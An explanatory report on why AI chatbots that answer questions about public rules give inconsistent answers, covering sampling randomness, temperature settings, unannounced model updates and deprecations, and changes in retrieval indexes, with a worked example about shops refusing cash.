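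Most of the variation in wording did not change the chosen answer. The figures below are for GPT-4o, and each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Question set | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% of questions | 46.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

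These percentages use a stricter standard than the stability figure defined earlier, because a question with nine matching answers out of ten counts as a failure here. The accounting questions are the closest to questions about tax or benefit rules. GPT-4o answered 89 percent of them correctly at least once in ten runs, but only 58 percent correctly every time, so asking each question once could not have shown which answers were dependable.

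Longer replies were less stable, which makes sense because each additional word is another chance to diverge. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured variation may come from the software that extracted the chosen option from each reply. But when they ran one of the smaller models on their own machines, without the techniques that providers use to speed up processing, its output was identical every time, which fits the batch explanation. The models they tested are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

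### Which current models accept a temperature

The advice to set the temperature to zero applies only to models with a temperature setting, which many of the newest models lack. The table combines Anthropic's *migration guide*, Google's developer documentation and Suzuki's requests from October 2026 with two studies in which the question came up during other tests. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested models on removing personal details from hospital notes, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on an economics exam.

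| Model | What happens to a request for temperature zero | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5; Claude Sonnet 5 | Error | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5; GPT-6 Astra and Luna | Error | Suzuki |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Google |
| DeepSeek R1 | Accepted, without effect | *Wrong and More Confident* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Suzuki |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Accepted | Palacios and colleagues |

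Some models accept a temperature setting only in certain modes. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's forum, lists GPT-5.2 as allowing one when reasoning is off. In *predictable outputs*, Cohere still offers a seed for a model from May 2026 but warns that updates to the model may make an old seed useless.

A request that succeeds doesn't prove that its temperature setting took effect. *Wrong and More Confident* describes a request to GPT-5.5 with a temperature of 1.5, which that model doesn't support. The request succeeded when sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. If a supplier says that its chatbot runs at temperature zero, a tester should ask which model it uses and which service its requests go through.

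The presence of the setting is also a poor guide to stability. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. The tests used programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Ten of the fourteen model-service pairs changed their verdict on at least one prompt within a day, and two more did so only between days.

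GPT-6 Luna was the least stable, with changed verdicts on 14 prompts through OpenAI and 18 through Microsoft's Azure. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 10 or 11, depending on the service. On one prompt about whether a study had used enough meters, five runs of Opus 5.5 produced all three possible verdicts. The temperature setting has no effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet the model changed no verdict within a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero and changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's service and none through Amazon's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A score of zero means only that no change appeared in five runs, and fifty runs might have revealed some.

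Suzuki could turn down the reasoning for eight of the combinations, and in seven of them more verdicts changed than before. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the number of changed verdicts rose from 14 to 42, although some of the increase may come from replies that hit the length limit before giving a verdict. Reasoning may help a model settle some near-ties before it gives a verdict, but Suzuki tested the services from outside and could not establish the cause.

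### What public chat pages show

When someone uses a chatbot through its public chat page, the provider chooses the model version, the system prompt and any web search, and may route two identical questions differently. Makhortykh and colleagues audited three chatbots in 2024 through their ordinary chat pages, using prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Vasilyev (2026) reports in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* that repeating a prompt in a new chat produced replies that differed in accuracy for up to 53 percent of the prompts.

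Newer chatbots reversed their answers less often in Vasilyev's own study, which ran for 30 days in the autumn of 2026. Vasilyev asked them to score the long-term effect of each of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, then immediately sent the same prompt again in a new chat. The two scores for an action had opposite signs in less than 1 percent of pairs for the Claude models, 2.3 percent for Mistral's chatbot and almost 4 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

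The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 53 percent to 4 percent is not a measure of progress. Makhortykh and colleagues counted prompts with any difference in accuracy, while Vasilyev counted only complete reversals, on matters of political judgment with no official answer. Neither study asked about the rules of a public body or a company. Still, at a busy benefits office, a reversal rate of 4 percent would mean that about 40 of every 1,000 pairs of people with the same question got opposite advice.

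Both 2026 studies included Gemini 3.6 Flash. Through Google's two programming interfaces, it was among the steadiest models. Its verdict changed on no prompts through one interface and on one prompt through the other. On the public chat page, it reversed its answers more often than any other chatbot in Vasilyev's study. The tasks were very different, so the chat page may not be the cause, but stable answers through a programming interface are weak evidence that the page people use is also stable.

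### How a chatbot can become stable and wrong

Reducing randomness makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. In the worked example, the model favored "Yes", which is the wrong answer. About 27 of every 100 shopkeepers would get the right answer at temperature 1, about one would at 0.2, and none would at zero. Stability would rise from 73 percent to 100 percent as the temperature fell from 1 to zero. If "No" had been one point ahead instead, lowering the temperature to zero would have given everyone the right answer.

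An operator who makes a chatbot's replies identical also loses a warning sign. Someone who asks the cash question ten times at temperature 1 will probably get contradictory replies, and so have a reason to look up the rule that ten identical replies would not give them. Suzuki notes that researchers use disagreement between runs as a sign that a model is uncertain.

Lowering the temperature may also move the variation somewhere else. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the researcher Miller's advice against evaluating models at temperature zero for this reason. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance, a measure of how widely results scatter, and raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, although the model had gained no knowledge.

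The variation can reappear when people word the question differently. Suppose "Yes" scores 0.1 points higher than "No" with one phrasing of the cash question and 0.1 points lower with another. At temperature 1, the chatbot answers "Yes" about 52 percent of the time with the first phrasing and 48 percent with the second. At temperature zero, leaving rounding aside, it always answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. A tester who repeats only one phrasing will get the same answer every time and miss the difference.

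## How unannounced changes to the model or its instructions shift answers

An update can change which of two answers a chatbot is more likely to give. In the worked example, "Yes" scored one point higher than "No", and 73 percent of shopkeepers heard that they could refuse cash. If an update puts "No" one point ahead, that share falls to 27 percent. The chat page looks the same, and a shopkeeper who asked last week doesn't learn that most people are now told "No".

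### What can change behind the same name

An unannounced change can come from the operator that runs the chatbot, such as a city or an airline, or from the provider that supplies the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts that either can change while the name stays the same. The table shows five of them, with invented examples of how changing each one could affect the answer to the cash question. Changes to the documents that a chatbot searches can also shift its answers.

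| What changes | Who can change it | Possible effect on the cash question |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider or operator | "No" becomes likelier than "Yes" |
| Routing, the choice among several models | Provider or operator | Two shopkeepers reach different models |
| System prompt | Operator, or provider on its own chat page | "Don't give legal advice" turns an answer into a refusal |
| Filters | Provider or operator | A stricter filter blocks a correct reply |
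| Reasoning effort, how much the model works out before replying | Provider or operator | A shorter check misses the exception for cash-to-card machines |

Routing can depend on who is asking. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it offered the model on eligible paid plans but not to free or logged-out users, and warned that availability might vary during the rollout. Two people asking ChatGPT the same question on the same day could therefore reach different models. Routing can also replace one model with another. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but an operator who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model and received the new one.

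Filters can differ between two services that sell the same model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. An operator who moves a chatbot from OpenAI's service to Azure may therefore see new refusals.

Providers announce some of these changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API. The update kept the model's name and aimed to make its replies more readable, with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Even a change of style can affect answers about rules, because a shorter reply has less room for exceptions. And even when developers know about an update, a city that uses the model in its chatbot may not tell the shopkeepers who use it.

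Providers leave other changes out of their public records. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they examined publish a list of changes, but these lists cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Seven of the nine also run a chat page, and none of them discloses which dated version of its model it uses there. One person did the scoring, although the co-author checked the evidence, and the study could not cover what providers tell customers privately.

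### Aliases and snapshots

Operators ask for a model by name, and the name may be an alias or a snapshot. The provider can point an alias at a newer version whenever it chooses. OpenAI's "Chat Latest" refers to the latest Instant model used in ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version, so an operator who asks for one should keep getting the same model.

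The difference can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had flipped.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot, so a tester has to look it up in the provider's documentation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the undated name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an alias for the newest dated version. From the next generation on, undated names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" are themselves snapshots.

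Snapshots protect well against change, but not completely. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety filters and sampling logic around a fixed model can still change, which occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior".

Facchini measured a difference of this kind in a snapshot of GPT-4.1. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model received 5,400 requests to decide whether to invest in a startup. Both rounds used exactly the same prompts and requested the version dated 14 April 2025. The model favored founders from elite universities both times, but their advantage was about a fifth smaller in the second round. Facchini could not establish the cause, and the 2025 records don't include the model name that OpenAI's server returned.

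*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. But the test was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs would explain the result equally well.

### Why careful operators still have to change models

Providers eventually switch old snapshots off. These are some of the dates that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed in late 2026:

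| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

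After the shutdown date, requests for the old snapshot fail, so the operator must switch to another model to keep the chatbot working. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Services that resell a model may keep it longer. For example, Amazon's service still listed Claude 3 Haiku 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

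The suggested replacement may be less stable than the model it replaces. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-4.1, was the least stable commercial model in Suzuki's tests. Both providers advise operators to test a replacement before switching. The best time to test is during the notice period, because operators can't ask the old model new questions after it ends. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't face this deadline.

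### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, and many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this. The first version of the study had asked only about primes, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "composite" would seem to have lost its ability. The critics tested 500 composite numbers, found this switch, and concluded that both versions of the model had mostly been guessing.

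The published figures of 84 percent in March and 51 percent in June come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. A model that always says "composite" would score 50 percent on that test, so the June figure still supports the critics. The March figure is harder to explain as guessing, but the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, more than half of which are even and so easy to recognize, while the critics removed numbers with small factors. A test of a rules chatbot can mislead in the same way if the right answer to every question is "no".

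Formatting caused another apparent decline. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks although the prompt asked for code only. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that worked rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. The model had become better at writing code but worse at following the formatting instruction, so a business whose software expected bare code would still have seen more failures.

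Other changes were substantive. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of opinion-survey questions in March but 22.1 percent in June, when it more often replied that it had no personal opinions. On the same survey, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8 percent of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7 percent, so randomness can't account for most of the change. Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly dated, so their results show how much an update can change answers, but not that OpenAI made one in secret.

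### Near-daily questions in 2024

Comparing answers from only two dates can't show whether they changed gradually or overnight. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election from July to November 2024, repeating most of them every day. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and tracked how far it was from the average answer to that question.

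The answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The researchers could explain only the last shift, which came when OpenAI pointed the alias "gpt-4o" at a newer snapshot. The shift on 3 September affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude models the researchers had requested by snapshot. It would be odd for two competitors to update their models on the same day. The study also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in the researchers' own program is another possible explanation.

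The examples Cen and colleagues published are mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Kamala Harris was not currently the nominee. Afterwards it still declined, but said that the nominees were not confirmed. Later that month, in a similar refusal, it added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. Most people would act the same way on either version, so a measured shift in meaning isn't always a substantive change.

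The study used programming interfaces because chat pages limited the number of questions and could tailor replies to earlier chats. It therefore couldn't show what ordinary users saw.

### Thirty days on consumer chat pages

Vasilyev's study tested the chat pages themselves from 13 September to 12 October 2026. It covered five configurations: Mistral's chatbot in its "Think" mode, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Twice a day, one prompt asked for scores from −5 to +5 for 40 presidential actions, and another asked for scores from 1 to 5 for 15 hypothetical reforms. The chatbots also stated their confidence and gave a short reason. The study collected 16,500 judgments in all.

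Most judgments stayed stable. Across all chatbots and days, 94 percent of the scores for presidential actions were within one point of the middle score for that action. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The two effort levels of Opus 5 differed by 0.38 points, about as much as repeated runs at the same level, so extra reasoning made little difference here.

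Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but kept the same order for both runs within a day, so the new order probably caused this increase, rather than the passage of a day. After this initial increase, the answers drifted slowly. Except for Mistral, runs 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, which is less than most pairs of different chatbots differed on a single day.

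Three abrupt changes interrupted this pattern.

| Chatbot and measure | Usual | During or after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, length of comments | 71 characters | 83 characters |
| Sonnet 5, share of actions scored zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Mistral, length of comments on actions | 31 characters | 90 characters |
| Mistral, confidence in action scores (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Opus 5 at high effort, share of actions scored zero | 0.3–1.0% | 8.0% |
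| Opus 5 at maximum effort, share of actions scored zero | 0.2–2.5% | 14.3% |

Vasilyev detected the Sonnet 5 change by asking the Claude models every day when their training data ended. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but from 18 to 24 September it gave August 2026 every day except the 22nd. On those six days its comments were longer, and it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested. On the 22nd it gave January again, and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's answers about itself are unreliable, but these measures changed together, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. No published source explains the change. The sizes of Sonnet's scores for presidential actions hardly changed.

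An update to Mistral's service partly explains the change in its scores. On 27 September, Mistral renamed the private mode in the interface Vasilyev was using, and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. The company said in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new version of the service in phases, but it didn't identify the model behind that version. For a time, two customers could therefore have been using different systems. Mistral's scores became more moderate and stayed that way for the rest of the study. The new system was also more consistent, with the average difference between same-day runs falling from 0.66 to 0.46 points.

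The change in Opus 5 is the most puzzling. On five days between 15 and 21 September, the model at both effort levels gave more neutral scores, expressed less confidence and used words such as "uncertain" about twice as often. This stopped on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the study, and the model always gave the same training cutoff date. The change appeared at both effort levels together, so the cause was probably something they shared.

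Vasilyev chose those five days only after seeing the results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. A fairer comparison, between all the days before the release and all the days from the release onward, still showed statistically significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

The chatbots in this test were judging policies rather than looking up rules. A score that moves from −3 to −2 still expresses the same overall view, but a shopkeeper asking about a rule needs a "yes" or a "no". A rules chatbot may also be less sensitive to a change of model, because retrieval, when it works, supplies the relevant guidance. Vasilyev repeated any run in which a chatbot refused to give scores, so the data can't be used to tell whether refusals became more common, which is one of the changes that would matter most to someone asking about a benefit or a fare.

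### How an update can raise accuracy and still reverse answers

Suppose a city tests its chatbot on 100 questions and finds that it answers 80 correctly. The city then switches to a newer model. Eight answers that were wrong become right, and three that were right become wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
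| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 percent, but 11 answers changed, with eight becoming right and three becoming wrong. Reporting only the two accuracy figures would hide the new errors. If the cash question is one of them, shopkeepers who heard last month that they must accept cash will now hear that they may refuse it.

The public may not benefit from the gain either. Suppose the three newly wrong questions make up 12 percent of what people ask, while the eight newly right ones make up 5 percent. The share of people who get a right answer then falls by 7 percentage points, even though the test score rose by 5.

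Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. For example, when Qwen3 replaced the open-weight model Qwen2.5, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, to the howler monkey. Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the questions, which gives 3 percent in the city's case, while Sheng and Lu divide by the questions the old model got right, which gives 3.75 percent.

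Many answers can change even when the average score barely moves. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that more answers went from right to wrong in updates that brought smaller overall gains. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell 4.2 points, from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Up to 8.2 percent of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, with 4 percent going the other way. The comparison used one run of each version, so some of those changes may have been run-to-run inconsistency.

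Predicting which answers will reverse is also hard. In Sheng and Lu's tests of small open-weight models, negative flips (questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong) were not just the questions on which the old model had been least confident. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old model, but an operator who rents a model can do this only until the provider shuts the old one down.

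## How changes in the documents or the search change the answer

A chatbot's answers can change even when its operator keeps the same model, system prompt and settings for months. The retrieval step gives the model only a few passages for each question, and different passages can lead to a different answer.

### How the search picks passages

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts every page into passages. GOV.UK Chat cuts pages at their headings, so a passage is usually one heading and the text under it. According to the Government Digital Service, the model also receives the headings above each passage, which helps when a passage begins with something like "This doesn't apply if".

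An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system for Korean policy reports described in *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 numbers per passage. The stored passages and their embeddings make up the search index.

The same embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the search looks for the passages with the nearest lists. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. If every list has been scaled to length 1, the search calculates it by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With lists of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.96. A passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The search gives the highest-scoring passages, often five or eight, to the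 language model.

Suppose a New York City shopkeeper asks, "My shop has a machine that turns cash into prepaid cards. Do I have to accept cash?" The chatbot gives the model five passages. The one that states the exception uses legal language that doesn't match the question well, so it ranks fifth. Then the city publishes a page about customers' right to pay in cash. The scores below are invented.

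| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops must accept cash | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalties for refusing cash | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| New page: your right to pay in cash | 0.79 | – | 3 |
| How to report a shop that refuses cash | 0.78 | 3 | 4 |
| Which notes a shop must take | 0.76 | 4 | 5 |
| Exception for shops with a cash-to-card machine | 0.74 | 5 | 6 |

Before the new page appeared, the model received the passage containing the exception and could answer "Not in your case". Now it receives five passages about the duty to accept cash and none about the exception, so it answers "Yes". The exception's text and score haven't changed. Both pages are accurate, so an editor who checked them would find nothing wrong.

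Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured how adding documents displaces earlier search results. They ran 100 searches on about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more, and ran the searches again. On average, about 80 percent of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50, and those that stayed kept the same relative order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the top 50 places, as one would expect if they were as relevant as the old ones. The share of original results that stayed varied by search, from 64 to 92 percent with one type of index.

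### How often a larger collection changes the answer

Different passages often lead to the same answer. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) measured how often the answer changes when the search covers more documents. The experiment divided a fixed copy of part of the web into seven parts. The same model, with the same prompt and settings, answered each of 400 general-knowledge questions twice by searching one part, then twice by searching all seven. A judging model decided which answers agreed without knowing which search had produced them.

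Two answers disagreed 10.9 percent of the time when they came from the same index and 21.1 percent of the time when they came from different indexes. The larger index accounts for about 10 percentage points of the second figure, and the rest is run-to-run inconsistency. A tester who asked each question once before and once after the change would have attributed about twice as much disagreement to the index as it caused.

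For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it twice named the *Devastator* with the small index and twice named the *Executor*, a different ship, with the large one. Some changes were improvements. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system twice replied that it didn't know with the small index and twice named the right actor with the large one.

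Adding documents to the index changed the answers but did not make them less consistent. Repeated answers agreed 89.75 percent of the time with the large index and 88.5 percent with the small one.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains offset most of the losses. In 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 began to match it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which didn't affect the accuracy score. Some of those may have been acceptable answers, because the scoring required the whole text to match.

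A typical public body would probably see a smaller effect. With Ning's larger index, the two searches for a question shared only about one document in eight on average, while a city that adds a few pages a week changes its collection far less. The effect also depends on the questions, since a similar test with 200 trivia questions found a difference of only about 2 points. Searching the general web also made the model slightly less accurate than answering from memory, which would be surprising for a chatbot with a good collection of official guidance.

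### Sudden steps and variation within a day

Some retrieval changes affect a chatbot's answers once, when someone alters the documents or the search. Others can cause two people who ask the same question minutes apart to get different answers.

| Cause | Step on a date? | Variation within a day, with nothing updated? |
|---|---|---|
| Pages added, edited or withdrawn | Yes | No |
| Old and new rules both in the index | Yes, when the second page arrives | Possible, if the model chooses between them differently |
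| Pages cut in a new way | Yes | No |
| New embedding model | Yes | No |
| Approximate search | Possible, when the operator rebuilds the index | Possible, if servers hold different copies |
| Live web search | Yes | Yes |
| A model that rewrites the question | Yes, if the operator changes it | Yes |

The documents on a large website can change several times a day. GOV.UK Chat's index takes in every published edit, so the chatbot may search a slightly different collection in the afternoon than it did in the morning.

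An edit can change an answer even if the rule stays the same. If an editor rewrites the exception for cash-to-card machines in plain language, that passage's similarity score may rise enough to bring it back into the top five. If a page is withdrawn, the next-best passage takes its place, and the model may answer from that passage, refuse, or rely on what it learned in training.

### Old and new rules in the same index

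When a rule changes, an organization may publish a new page but leave the old rule in a leaflet or FAQ. The search can then return both versions, and if the model gives them nearly equal weight, the one it uses may vary from run to run.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how outdated documents affect answers, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Even when the search found the current passage, an outdated one alongside it reduced the models' performance by at least 20 percent. This happened although the prompt included the current date and the date each document last changed, and told the models to prefer the newest information. When the search found only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas with no passages they tended to say that they didn't know. These were open-weight models from 2024, and newer ones may handle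 dates better.

*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026), a more recent test, suggests that the problem remains. It made controlled changes to documents and search settings and checked whether the answers responded as they should. It used 300 questions from each of five sets, four about company financial reports and one about invented people and places. In ten trials, the system had consistently answered these questions correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

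| Change | Failures, lowest to highest of the five sets |
|---|---|
| Passage boundaries moved by half a passage | 7.3–11.0% |
| Each passage split in two | 5.0–14.7% |
| Neighboring passages merged | 2.3–8.1% |
| Embedding model replaced with a larger one | 0–13.6% |
| Three passages retrieved instead of one | 2.1–9.3% |
| Contradictory statement added to the document | 11.5–27.6% |

For the first five changes, a failure usually means that the answer changed or disappeared even though the documents still supported the original answer. For the last change, it usually means that the answer didn't reflect the new statement. The original system retrieved only one passage per question, which probably made it more likely to fail than a system that retrieves five or eight.

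### Cutting pages differently

Where a document is split into passages can affect the answer, because the split can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose "Shops must accept cash" ends one passage and "This doesn't apply if the shop has a cash-to-card machine" begins the next. A search that finds only the first passage gives the model the rule without its exception. Moving the boundary by one sentence would put them together without changing what people see on the website.

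An operator may change how it splits its pages into passages, either to improve the search or because it has changed suppliers. In March 2025, GOV.UK Chat's developers considered replacing their own search with a Google service. Their decision record, *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), lists the way the service split pages as one reason for keeping their own search. The service could vary only the size of the passages, but the developers wanted to split each page according to its structure and link users to the relevant part.

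### A new embedding model

Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an operator that switches models has to compute new ones for the whole collection. Every question then gets a new ranking. Wang and Tallent ran the same 100 searches of 5,000 documents with three embedding models. Any two models had only 43 to 54 percent of their top 50 results in common, and they ranked even the shared documents quite differently. Wang and Tallent didn't generate answers from these results, but Kim and colleagues found failure rates of 0 to 13.6 percent after such a switch, so the effect on answers can be much smaller than the effect on rankings.

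GOV.UK Chat changed its embedding model in 2025. It used an OpenAI model in March, according to the decision record, and Amazon's Titan by October, according to DSIT. The Government Digital Service says it tested several models and chose Titan for its balance of quality and efficiency. It has not reported how many answers changed as a result.

### Approximate search

Comparing a question with each of 700,000 passages is slow, so many systems use an approximate search, which takes shortcuts and may miss a close match. Building the shortcuts often involves random choices, and engineers have suspected that these choices make results vary from run to run.

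Wang and Tallent built each type of index five times from the same embeddings, with the same starting number for the random steps, and got identical results every time. Splitting the collection across four computers made no difference. An operator that rebuilds its index without fixing the starting number could still get slightly different results. If several servers hold separately built copies of such an index, two people asking at the same time could get different passages, depending on which server handles each question.

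### Live web search

A chatbot that searches the live web depends on a collection of pages that its operator doesn't control. A search engine can add, drop or re-rank pages at any moment, and the results may include rules from another city or from last year. Ning used a fixed copy of the web, and Khoeurn and colleagues turned web search off, so their results leave out this source of variation. GOV.UK Chat avoids it by searching only its own index of official guidance.

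### When a model rewrites the question

Some chatbots use a model to rewrite the question before the search. This can turn a follow-up such as "What about online orders?" into a complete question, or split a complicated question into two. But the model may word the rewrite differently each time, so the search runs on a slightly different query.

Khoeurn and colleagues ran 100 questions three times through two systems. The simple one searched with the user's exact words and retrieved the same passages every time. In the other system, MARO, a model wrote search queries for some questions, so the passages could vary. One question was about trucks' share of registered vehicles in 2020 and their share of fine-particle pollution. In the first run, the software removed the year from both search queries along with the list numbering. The searches still found the 2020 figures, and the answer got full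 marks. The same question scored zero in the third run. If the software removed the year from a query about a tax or benefit rate, the search could easily return last year's rate.

MARO's average correctness score, on a scale from 0 to 2, ranged from 1.40 to 1.54 over the three runs, while the simple system's ranged from 1.31 to 1.33. Rewriting may not have caused the wider range, since versions of MARO with additional steps varied less, and MARO was much steadier with a different language model. The researchers also warn that three runs are too few to estimate the variation well.

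*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) provides better evidence that wording matters. It compared different wordings of the same question, such as a short and a longer way of asking how to close a savings account. The search returned five passages for each wording. Across six sets of questions, two wordings shared on average 27 to 52 percent of all the passages that either one retrieved, or about two or three passages out of five.

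The answers agreed 48 to 78 percent of the time when each wording used its own passages, and 68 to 89 percent when all the wordings used the same passages. Differences in retrieval therefore lowered agreement by 9 to 22 points, depending on the question set, although the wording itself also affected the answers. The model was small and dates from 2024, so newer chatbots may do better. But the researchers had already turned off random word choice, so a temperature of zero would not have prevented these differences.

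### When the answer should change

A change in the documents should sometimes change the answer. Kim and colleagues built their test on the distinction between edits that leave the relevant facts alone, after which the answer should keep its meaning, and edits that change those facts, after which the answer should change to match. Applying this distinction to rules gives four cases.

| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
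|---|---|---|
| The rule changed | Correct, if it matches the new rule | Fault: the answer is out of date |
| The rule stayed the same | Fault, unless it corrects an earlier error | Correct, if it was right before |

New York State's ban on shops refusing cash took effect on 21 March 2026. A chatbot asked whether a shop there may refuse cash could change its answer too early or too late. If the state published guidance in February, a search that favors recent pages might find it immediately, and the chatbot might start answering "no" several weeks early. If an old page stayed in the search index, the chatbot might still answer "yes" in April. A tester therefore needs to know both when the rule took effect and when the page changed.

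Documents can also change a great deal without affecting the answers they support. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examined 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI programs, after its collection of technical documents had changed. By October 2025, 202 of the questions still had documents that supported an answer, sometimes in another project where the relevant code had moved. Search systems that did better before the changes also tended to do better afterwards. These results don't show that the right passage would still reach the model. The researchers also caution that other subjects may behave differently, because the answers may change.

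### What GOV.UK and New York City have disclosed

GOV.UK Chat's builders have published enough detail to show where its answers could change. A program first removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data, which reduces more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. The search then ranks results by similarity to the question and by document type, using weights that data scientists set with help from content designers. Changing a weight could move an exception to a rule into or out of the top results, even if the guidance stayed the same. The Government Digital Service says that retrieval is still in development and that some unusual phrasings still cause problems.

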